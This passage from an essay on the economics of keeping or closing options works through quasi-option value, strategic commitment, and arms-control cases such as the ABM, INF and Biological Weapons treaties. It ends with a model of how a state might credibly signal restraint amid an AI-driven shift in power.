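| Wait, then choose | 320 | 140 | 230 |

An official who compares only the first two plans will clear the forest. Waiting gives the government only 20 from the forest in the first period, instead of 80 from farming, but it is still better by 30 because the government can later keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't. This 30 is the quasi-option value, the expected gain from delaying an irreversible choice until more is known.

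Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts, himself included, made this substitution.

The general reason is an inequality. Write K for the value of keeping the forest in the second period and C for the value of clearing it then. The average of the better of the two is at least as large as the better of the two averages:

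E[max(K, C)] ≥ max(E[K], E[C]).

In the example, the left side is 210 and the right side is 170. The difference can never be negative, because someone who receives news is free to ignore it.

Fisher calls this difference of 40 the option value and argues that it equals the value of being able to postpone an investment, as the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck define it. In this example, however, being able to postpone is worth only 30, because a government that expected no news would clear the forest at once and get 200. The 40 is what the news is worth to a government that has already decided not to clear the forest yet. The OECD cites a 2014 proof by Traeger that the two ideas are distinct.

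Waiting is worthwhile only if the government's information is accurate enough. Waiting for a report that is right 80 per cent of the time yields 204 on average. If the report is right only 75 per cent of the time, waiting yields 197.5, and the government should clear the forest now.

Delay can also do irreversible damage, so keeping options open sometimes means acting early. A government that postpones cutting carbon emissions avoids spending money it can't recover, but the emissions stay in the atmosphere for centuries. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a simple model of this choice, in which waiting can be best when scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action is best when learning is slow and a tipping point may be near.

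The effect does not always hold in theory either. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

There are few estimates of how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the answers implied that people wanted compensation of more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement if they had to give up a year of learning. The sample was small and the question was hypothetical, so the Costa Rican result seems the better guide, at least for forests.

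### Nature does not respond, but a rival does

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the government learns about the forest as time passes, whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. The government's choice also doesn't affect how likely the plants are to be valuable.

The same is true of a village that fears a flood. If the villagers burn their only bridge to higher ground, they lose their way out, and the river is just as likely to rise. An attacking army, however, may stay home because the bridge is gone. The inequality above compares averages taken over the same probabilities, so it doesn't apply when closing an option changes those probabilities.

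Quasi-option value still matters in conflicts, because a defender facing an army is also uncertain about things the army doesn't control, such as next year's harvest, and about things the army has already decided. If the attacker has made up its mind to come, the defender can't deter it by giving up options, just as it couldn't deter a flood.

### When closing an option pays

Suppose a rival will attack if an option stays open. Let q be the chance that it would attack even if the player closed the option. Let G be what the player gains if the rival yields, and L the added loss if it does not. Closing the option pays when

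(1 − q)G > qL.

Giving up an option is worthwhile only when q is below G/(G + L). In the bridge game G and L are both 1, so q must be below one half for the defender to gain by burning the bridge. In the earlier example of a nuclear crisis, where the defender stands to gain 10 and risks losing 90, the limit is 10 per cent.

The condition applies only to rivals who would attack if the bridge stood. Suppose 60 per cent of possible attackers would never come, 15 per cent would come only if the bridge stands, and 25 per cent would come regardless. Burning the bridge makes no difference to the 60 per cent, so q is the share of the other 40 per cent who would come regardless. That is 62.5 per cent, and the defender should keep the bridge. It is easy to include the 60 per cent by mistake, in which case he would put q at 25 per cent and might burn the bridge.

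The condition also leaves out the option's other uses. If the bridge's other uses, including any the defender hasn't thought of yet, are worth F on average, he loses F by burning it, whether or not the attacker comes. He should then burn it only if (1 − q)G exceeds qL + F. If F is 0.2, the limit on q in the bridge game drops from 50 to 40 per cent.

A defender who expects to gain by burning the bridge may still do better to wait, because he can burn it tomorrow but may not be able to rebuild it. Suppose q is 30 per cent and a spy will soon report whether this attacker is determined. Burning the bridge now raises the defender's expected payoff by 0.4. Waiting for the report and burning the bridge only if that will work raises it by 0.7. If there is a chance w that the attack comes before the report, the expected gain from waiting falls to 0.7(1 − w), which is still more than 0.4 as long as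 w is below about 43 per cent.

A defender who waits is using quasi-option value in a strategic setting, and this is probably the best argument for flexibility in a conflict. Even if commitment works, committing before finding out what kind of rival one faces gives up information that may be easy to get. The argument is weak when the rival is about to move, and L is hard to estimate in any case, because it depends on what would happen after the plan had failed.

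### Uncertainty and the first mover

Firms face this choice when they decide how much to produce. A firm that commits first to a large output can make its rival produce less, but it must choose before it knows what the market will be like. Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, modelled a firm that can either commit early or wait, but cannot combine the two. Ruble (2016) explains in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty* that they found the firm prefers to lead unless demand is very uncertain, in which case it gives up its first move.

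A rescaled version of Ruble's example with uncertain costs shows why. Two firms sell the same product, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Capacity costs 50 a unit today and is equally likely to cost more or less tomorrow.

If the first firm buys 25 units of capacity today and costs don't change, its rival's best response is to produce 12.5 units. The price is then 62.5 and the first firm earns 312.5. If both firms wait and choose at the same time, each produces about 16.7 units and earns about 278. So with no uncertainty, the first firm earns about 35 more by moving first.

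Now suppose capacity will cost either 30 or 70 tomorrow. A firm that waits earns about 544 if the cost is 30 and 100 if it is 70, for an average of 322. It gains more from a low cost than it loses from a high one because it can expand or cut back accordingly. A firm that commits to 25 units still averages 312.5, so it would do better to wait.

| Cost of capacity tomorrow | Buy 25 units today | Wait | Buy some today, add more if cheap |
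|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for certain | 312.5 | 277.8 | 312.5 |
| 40 or 60 | 312.5 | 288.9 | 312.5 |
| 30 or 70 | 312.5 | 322.2 | 328.5 |
| 25 or 75 | 312.5 | 347.2 | 351.6 |

Neither firm in this example is risk-averse. Dewit and Leahy (2006) point out in *Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly* that risk aversion would only strengthen the case for flexibility.

The last column drops Spencer and Brander's assumption that a firm must choose between committing and waiting. If the cost will be 30 or 70, the firm does best to buy 15 units today, the amount a leader would choose if it knew costs would be high, and add about 8 more if costs turn out low. It then keeps some first-mover advantage if costs are high and loses no flexibility if they are low. Giovanni Maggi showed in 1996 that some early commitment like this is always profitable, provided the market would still be worth serving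 in the worst case. This considerably weakens the conclusion that uncertainty destroys the value of moving first, because uncertainty destroys only the value of committing to everything at once.

Rivals also limit how long a firm can wait before investing. Mason and Weeds (2009), in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*, compared a lone investor with one who fears that somebody else will invest first. As uncertainty grows, the return that the lone investor holds out for rises without limit, but competition caps the return that the other investor will wait for.

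How fast a commitment becomes final also matters. In Dewit and Leahy's model, if firms can fix their investment immediately, one may lead while the other waits. If building takes time and firms can still revise their plans, either both invest early or both wait. They cite the chemical company Kerr-McGee, which brought out its investment plans before its rival Du Pont had finished expanding, forcing Du Pont to revise its own. Sony did better against Philips, which decided to build a compact disc plant in the United States only after Sony's was fully running.

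### Closing an option partly

Eliminating an option entirely is an extreme step, and players can often get some of the benefit from a weaker commitment. How much credibility they lose depends on how they weaken it.

A player needs to rule out only the options his rival hopes he will take, and he loses the least by leaving the rest open. A defender, for example, has to give up retreating, but he can still decide whether to fight on the riverbank or on the hill behind it.

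In an example from Bizzotto and colleagues, a firm that can't commit produces 5/11 of a unit and earns about 0.12. If it could commit to exactly 1 unit, its rival would produce nothing and it would earn 0.40. If it can only choose between promising to produce at least 1.5 units and promising to produce less than that, it makes the first promise, produces exactly 1.5 and earns only 0.15, because the minimum is too high. Being free to produce more doesn't make the promise less credible, since the rival knows the firm would rather produce less.

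Bizzotto and colleagues prove that a firm can't lose by this kind of commitment if the available promises divide its possible outputs into unbroken ranges that don't overlap. At worst, it earns as much as in its least favourable outcome without commitment. The firm described earlier, which ended up worse off, had a promise that left it free to produce either very little or a lot, and its rival could expect the worse of the two. A firm that can also choose not to commit is safe from this loss.

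Minimums also help against temptation. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006) examines how a person should bind herself if she expects to be tempted to overspend but doesn't yet know what she will need, and finds that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. Her future self isn't a rival to be deterred, though, so this result supports the use of minimums more than it supports any claim about conflicts.

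An expiry date on a commitment lets the player choose again once he has learned more, but it makes the commitment less credible to a rival who would still gain by waiting for it to end. Suppose the defender can remove his bridge for a fixed number of months, and the ground loses 10 per cent of its value to the attacker each month. Taking the ground after n months is worth 2 × 0.9ⁿ to the attacker, against 1 for giving up the plan. If the bridge is gone for seven months, the attacker gives up, as he would if it were gone forever. If it is gone for six, he waits and then attacks. An expiry date also doesn't help a defender who meets a determined attacker in the second month, when the bridge is still gone.

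An escape clause protects against that case by releasing the player in circumstances named in advance. The defender might order his officers to fight unless the enemy brings more than 10,000 men. If only determined attackers can raise such an army, he loses nothing by including the clause. But any deterrable attackers who can also raise one will do so, and he no longer deters them. When q is 30 per cent and the clause covers every determined attacker, it is worth having as long as fewer than about 43 per cent of the deterrable ones can trigger it, by the same arithmetic as with the spy. The attacker should also be able to check the trigger, because a defender who wants to retreat has reason to overcount the enemy.

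Penalties don't require anyone to list in advance the circumstances in which a commitment should be broken. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices like these, which change a player's incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove actions. The difference matters most when something goes very badly wrong. Suppose 70 per cent of attackers can be deterred, 20 per cent are determined but of ordinary strength, and 10 per cent are determined and so strong that fighting them would give the defender a payoff of −10.

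| What the defender does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Keeps the bridge and retreats | 1.00 |
| Burns the bridge | 0.40 |
| Keeps the bridge, with a penalty of 1.5 for retreating | 1.35 |

With the penalty, he still fights an ordinary attacker, because retreating would give him −0.5 and fighting gives him 0. He retreats and accepts the penalty against the strongest attackers, so he loses credibility only with those who can make fighting worse than the penalty. That can still be a serious weakness, since it gives attackers a reason to become that strong.

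A government that promises to hold its currency at a fixed rate must decide how large to make the penalty for breaking that promise. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that a stronger commitment raises the penalty for departing from the rule, and that this is a key reason policymakers are reluctant to make one. Some designs for central banks use a penalty in a similar way. The government appoints a governor who is stricter about inflation than it is, and keeps the right to dismiss the governor but incurs a penalty if it does so. The governor keeps policy strict after ordinary shocks but relaxes it after an extreme one to avoid dismissal.

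A player can sometimes do better with a weaker commitment. Henkel (2002), in *The 1.5th Mover Advantage*, studied steps that bind a player only partly, such as announcing a price change. When each firm wants to raise its price if the other does, a firm that fixes a high price encourages its rival to raise its price too, but the rival can then undercut it. Henkel found that in such games a player gains from a partial commitment, which puts her between moving first and moving second.

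## Giving up the option to cheat: restraint and arms control

The defender at the bridge gives up an option so that a rival will back off. Two states that fear an arms race want mutual restraint, and either could try to bring it about by giving up its own ability to race. Whether this works depends on what the other state would do once it had nothing to fear from the first.

### Two games with opposite answers

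Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing to build a new weapon. They may be in either of these games:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 2 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. If the first state visibly destroys its means of racing, the second can get 3 by holding back or 4 by racing alone, so it races. The first state then gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got if both had raced. In the assurance game, after the same move, the second state can get 4 by holding back or 3 by racing alone, so it holds back and both get 4.

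A government may not know which kind of rival it faces. Suppose a state with the assurance-game payoffs expects a race, worth 2 to it, unless it gives up racing. If it does, it gets 4 if its rival has the same payoffs and 0 if its rival has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Giving up racing is worthwhile only if the rival is more likely than not to have the assurance-game payoffs.

Two states in an assurance game might not need to close any options. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), finds it far-fetched that they would fail to reach the good outcome if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk. The game theorist Robert Aumann had pointed out a difficulty with this in 1990. A state that intends to race still does better if the other holds back (3 rather than 2), so it would promise restraint too. The promise is therefore no evidence of restraint, and a state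 needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will hold back before holding back is its own better choice. If a state destroys its means of racing, the other no longer has this doubt.

### When both sides restrict themselves

Two states in a prisoner's dilemma can't reach mutual restraint by each volunteering to give up the option to race. If one expects the other to give it up, it prefers to keep its own and get the payoff of 4. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) states that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game.

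States can also restrict themselves partly, for example by ruling out tax rates below some minimum. In *Bilateral commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009) studied two players who can each rule out some of their own actions before choosing among the rest. They found that in some games both players end up better off than in any equilibrium of the original game.

A 2006 version of the paper explains why the gains are limited. It deals with actions on a scale, such as tax rates, where each player has a single best response to every level the other might choose. At least one player must end up at its best response. If restrictions kept both players away from their best responses, either could have gained by setting its own restriction slightly closer to its best response, because the other player's restriction would still have held that other player in place.

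Suppose two countries compete for the same capital. A country that sets a tax of t while the other sets t′ collects t(30 − t + t′/2). Without restrictions, both set a tax of 20 and collect 400. If both set 30, they would collect 450 each. But a country whose rival could not go below 30 would set 22.5 and collect 506, so it would not bind itself to 30 as well. The best they can do with voluntary restrictions is for one country to fix its tax at about 21.4 and the other to respond with about 20.4. The first then collects 402 and the second 414.

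Bade and colleagues use a similar model of tax treaties. Every treaty that the two countries would keep without outside enforcement makes both better off, but none is efficient. Dividing the commitment into smaller steps doesn't help. Other economists have found that gradual steps do help in models where each step changes what the players earn along the way.

### Commitments that depend on the other side's

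A state in a prisoner's dilemma would give up arms racing if doing so also bound its rival. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* described such promises for games in which one player moves second. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea to players who commit at the same time.

One of their examples is a divorce in which each spouse can cooperate or be aggressive, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each can hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs in the table above, two spouses with flexible lawyers get 3 each. A spouse who hires a tough lawyer instead gets 1, because the other side's lawyer is then aggressive too.

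A spouse never does worse by hiring a flexible lawyer than by doing anything else. Cooperation still isn't guaranteed, because if both spouses have hired tough lawyers, neither gains by switching alone.

Conditional commitments can also be circular. Suppose two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. The flexible lawyer, for example, only needs to know what kind of lawyer is on the other side.

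A treaty can bind both sides at the same time. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, took effect on the day the two governments exchanged their ratification documents, so neither had to limit its defences first and hope that the other would follow.

Players can use computer programs to make very precise conditional commitments. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered players who each submit a program that can read the other's text before it acts. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else meets a program that defects, and gets at most 1. This isn't circular, because each program only compares two texts and doesn't have to predict what the other will do.

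Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any combination of independent strategies that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against opponents trying to hurt it. Kalai and colleagues go further for two players by letting their commitments include a joint lottery. In their example, two players who fight get 2 each. If only one gives way, the one who fights gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, both get nothing. If they randomise independently with the same probabilities, each can get at most about 3.1 on average. If an even joint lottery decides who gives way, each gets 5 on average.

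These results show that cooperation is possible, but they also allow many lopsided outcomes, and they don't say which one the players will reach.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile, since an extra space in one copy would make both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that can cooperate without being identical. The simplest cooperates if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If there is a proof that two such programs cooperate with each other, both will find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that such a proof exists. The programs never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

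Reading an opponent's code has been harder in practice than in theory. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which analysing opponents' code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Governments face a harder problem because they have no source code to show each other and must judge an opponent's commitments from its missiles, factories and past behaviour.

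### Keeping the power to retaliate

States can also sustain restraint by dealing with each other repeatedly. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each races permanently if the other ever does. Let δ be the discount factor, so that a payoff next year is worth δ times the same payoff today. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets 4 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

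δ ≥ 1/3.

The threat to race is credible, because once both states are racing, neither gains by stopping alone.

But this works only if the victim can still race. If a state permanently destroys its means of racing, its rival can cheat and get 4 every year instead of 3, so no discount factor below 1 makes the rival prefer restraint. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state should therefore limit the weapons it builds but keep the ability to build more, so that its rival has a reason to cooperate.

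A slow response also weakens the threat. The victim may take years to notice the cheating, or to rebuild factories it has closed. If the cheater can race alone for k years, restraint requires δᵏ to be at least one third.

| Years the cheater races alone | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

Cheating may even destroy the victim's ability to respond. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. Suppose cheating in the arms race has a probability e of permanently disabling the victim's response, in which case the cheater gets 4 every year. Restraint then requires δ(1 − e) to be at least one third. If e is 50 per cent, δ must be at least 0.67, and if e is above two-thirds,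 restraint is impossible.

Permanent retaliation is also harsh if one state wrongly accuses the other of cheating, because both states' payoffs then drop from 3 to 1 for good. When δ is at least one half, a single year of racing is enough to deter cheating, and both states can return to restraint afterward.

### When a promise cannot survive a shift in power

Wars destroy lives and wealth, so there is normally some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that states may still fight because one of them can't commit to keeping the settlement. This can happen even if each knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

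One cause is a first-strike advantage. Suppose each of two states has a 70 per cent chance of winning all of a disputed territory if it attacks first, but only a 30 per cent chance if the other does. War costs each state 15 per cent of the territory's value. Each can expect 55 per cent from a surprise attack, so each needs at least that much to keep the peace. Since they can't both have 55 per cent, no division is stable. Both would still prefer an equal split to a war in which they attacked at the same time. Fearon doubts that the first-strike advantage has often been this large, even in July 1914. He thinks it more often makes war more likely by leaving fewer stable settlements.

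Another cause is a shift in power. Suppose a rising state has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today and will have a 70 per cent chance next year, and war destroys a fifth of whatever the winner gets. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent of the territory's value. If it waits, the rising state will demand at least what it could expect from war, which is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent. That leaves the declining state with at most 44 per cent. A patient declining state therefore fights now to avoid having to accept a worse peace later.

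The rising state would like to promise not to use its new strength, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise. It can do better by limiting how strong it becomes. If it holds its future chance of winning to 60 per cent, the declining state can keep 52 per cent by waiting, so it has no reason to attack. The rising state then gets at least 48 per cent, compared with 32 per cent from war. Fearon sees something similar in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make gains too.

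Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the same mechanism explains both causes. A state that decides not to strike first gives its opponent the advantage, which is a sudden shift in power. In both cases, war can follow when the shift is large and fast compared with what the two sides save by not fighting.

States face the same problem when they bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. The Winter War followed. Powell describes an exception that Fearon had found. If the territory can change hands in pieces so small that no single concession changes the balance of power much, the two states never fight. The weaker one still loses territory, but fighting is never better for it than giving up the next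 piece.

Disarmament can also shift power, because giving up weapons makes a state weaker. The state has to consider whether the other side will still want to keep its promises afterward.

### The ABM Treaty

A state that could shoot down most incoming missiles might attack first and survive the other side's weakened retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union preserved each other's ability to retaliate by limiting their missile defences. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, another reason for the limits was that each side would need fewer new missiles if it didn't have to overcome the other's defences.

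The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 26 May 1972, banned missile defences of a whole country, as well as any based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each side could keep two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty allowed research and defences against shorter-range missiles. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the side that wanted to withdraw judged whether they had.

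The United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on satellites to check compliance with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and each promised not to interfere with the other's. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found a large one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government denied any breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and dismantled the radar. A radar that size takes years to build, so the United States had plenty of time to respond.

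The Americans gave up more than the treaty required, deciding to shut down their one permitted site, in North Dakota, within months of activating it in October 1975. The Federation of American Scientists attributes this to high operating costs and limited capabilities. The treaty is therefore a weaker test of whether states will give up something valuable, because for much of the time it was in force, neither side could have built a defence that worked well.

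American interest in missile defence revived because of other countries. In January 2000 the Clinton administration proposed amendments to the ABM Treaty that would have allowed a site in Alaska. President George W. Bush, citing the danger of missiles from terrorists and "rogue states", announced on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty. The withdrawal took effect six months later, and the next day Russia announced its own withdrawal from START II, a treaty on offensive weapons, according to NTI, an American research organisation that works on nuclear risks. But President Putin had said the American decision did not threaten Russia, whose missiles could overcome any new defence. Boese (2002), in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*, found little protest elsewhere.

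The treaty lasted almost 30 years and ended without a crisis. Russia could still retaliate, so the treaty's end did not expose it to attack. It is less clear that the treaty kept defences small for so long, because cost and poor technology also discouraged building larger ones.

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, went further by requiring both sides to destroy weapons they already had. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline in June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side's inspectors watched the other crush, burn or blow up its missiles, and monitored one of the other's missile factories.

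Both sides had particular reason to fear these missiles, because some could reach their targets within minutes, leaving little time to respond. Destroying them reduced the advantage of striking first. Both sides kept thousands of longer-range nuclear weapons, so neither lost its power to retaliate. They could also keep missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft and reuse the nuclear material from the warheads.

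Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and accused the United States of breaches too. The Trump administration withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019. American officials also pointed to China, which had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned type.

Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched version of a naval cruise missile, which flew more than 500 kilometres. Destroying the missiles had therefore not removed the option for very long, since both countries still knew how to make them and had similar missiles at sea. This also meant that each could respond if the other cheated. The INF Treaty fits the model of repeated play quite well. Restraint lasted while both sides gained from it and could check on each other, and it ended in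 retaliation when one side concluded that the other had cheated.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, before any treaty required it, and the United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

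The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work in Biopreparat, ostensibly a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the scale of the work. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The United States says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

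The American government didn't lose much by giving up biological weapons, although the case resembles a prisoner's dilemma in which one state gives up an option and the other takes advantage. It had concluded that these weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and that a ban might discourage poorer countries from acquiring them. It would probably have given them up whatever the Soviet Union did, and it could still retaliate against a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

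The Soviet government also may not have known that it was cheating alone. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the American programme had continued in secret. If Soviet leaders thought the same, they did not see that the United States had given up its option, and even a rival with assurance-game payoffs might have continued the arms race. But this mistrust does not fully explain the size of the Soviet programme, and the leadership had an obvious interest in a weapon that it believed nobody could detect.

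A state that destroys its biological weapons gives up little of its ability to use them later, because it can quickly make more in laboratories that look ordinary. Missile defences are harder to rebuild in secret, because they need radars that satellites can see.

### South Africa and Ukraine

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and had begun a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in 1990. Workers had dismantled them by mid-1991, when the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed to inspections. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 1993. South Africa kept the enriched uranium and some of the expertise, but it has never rebuilt the weapons.

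De Klerk explained that the threat had gone. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Cold War was ending. Some observers think the government also did not want to leave the bombs to a future black-majority government. South Africa didn't disarm to obtain restraint from a particular enemy, and it disarmed in secret, so nobody outside could respond. It did benefit later from being able to show that it had disarmed, as it was ending its isolation. The case shows that a state can safely give up a weapon it no longer needs, which is much easier than giving one up while a rival remains dangerous.

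When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, although Moscow controlled the codes needed to launch them. Under an agreement of January 1994, Ukraine sent the warheads to Russia in exchange for fuel for its nuclear power stations. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

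Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine had given up its warheads permanently, while Russia had kept its army and only promised to respect Ukraine's borders. The exchange of warheads for fuel had gone better. In the first stage, Ukraine agreed to hand over at least 200 warheads within ten months while Russia delivered 100 tonnes of fuel, so each could stop if the other did. Once the last warhead was gone, Ukraine had no similar way to respond if Russia broke its promise.

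This doesn't settle whether Ukraine should have kept the weapons. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that only a nuclear deterrent would reliably protect Ukraine from Russia. But Ukraine would first have had to gain control of the warheads and learn to maintain them, without Western aid and possibly under sanctions. Russia would have faced a weak neighbour that was about to become much stronger, and Fearon's model predicts a preventive attack in that situation. By disarming, Ukraine may have avoided a war in the 1990s but left itself more exposed to one twenty years later.

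## Whether states can stabilize AI restraint by closing options

Some researchers fear that advanced AI could suddenly shift power between states. A country whose AI systems outperformed people at almost all mental work might design new weapons or cripple other countries' computer networks before anyone could catch up. In Fearon's account of war, a declining state attacks early because a later peace would be worse for it than fighting now. A rival that expected such a shift might therefore attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

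In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make such an attack less likely. They call the feared outcome a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get one's way in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. "Trampling" is their term for using that advantage to threaten another country's survival. Under their proposal, the United States would continue developing AI but commit itself not to trample anyone.

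They think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, because the United States would also have to be able to withstand nuclear retaliation. But a rival acts on what it believes, even if the belief is mistaken. For example, when Google DeepMind, a private company, built a program that played Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers saw it as an extension of American state power.

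### How much reassurance a rival needs

In Patell and Guest's model, a rising state sends a signal and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the rising state gets its advantage and decides whether to use it. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war now, the rival would lose 100 if it were trampled later, and an attack now would certainly prevent the trampling. The rival then attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 per cent.

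A rival that is sure the United States will get a decisive advantage will hold off only if it thinks the chance of the Americans using it is below 20 per cent. Suppose instead that the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get it. The rival will then hold off even if it thinks there is a 66 per cent chance that the Americans would use the advantage.

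This is why Patell and Guest consider restraint more practical than it first looks. They add that a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. But uncertainty may stop helping. If AI keeps improving, the rival may become surer that a decisive advantage is within reach, and a commitment that once satisfied it will no longer be enough.

### Why spending money does not prove restraint

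Sinking costs can work as a signal in deterrence because a resolute defender gains more from being believed than a bluffer does. When states signal restraint, however, an aggressive state that is bluffing gains more from being believed than a restrained one does. For example, dominating the rival might be worth 50 to the aggressive state and nothing to the restrained one.

| | Restrained state | Aggressive state |
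|---|---|---|
| Result if the rival attacks now | −20 | −20 |
| Result if the rival holds off | 0 | 50 |
| Most it would pay now to prevent an attack | 20 | 70 |

Both the restrained and the aggressive state would pay for a signal that costs less than 20, so the rival can't use it to tell them apart. If the signal costs more than 20, the restrained state would rather face the attack, while the aggressive one would still pay up to 70, so there is no price that only the restrained state would pay. Spreading the cost over later years doesn't help, because the state owes the money whatever it does.

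The result depends on how much each kind of state fears war. A restrained state willing to lose 90 to avoid war could accept a larger loss than the aggressive state in the table. But the rival would have to know both figures, and nobody can confidently estimate the value of domination.

A penalty that the state incurs only if it tramples someone works better. If the penalty is above 50, even an aggressive state loses by breaking its word, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind of state it faces. The rival still couldn't tell from the state's acceptance, since both kinds would accept such a penalty to avoid an attack.

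Patell and Guest doubt that any ordinary penalty would stay large enough. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and a state that dominated all the others would have little reason to care what they thought of it. American voters might also forgive a broken promise to an adversary if their country gained by it. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem.

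The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. A new president may want different things from the last one, and leaders may become more aggressive as domination becomes achievable. Suppose a restrained government has a 3 per cent chance each year of turning permanently aggressive. The chance that it does so within eight years is about 22 per cent. A rival that fully trusted today's leaders would still attack if it was sure they would gain the advantage in eight years.

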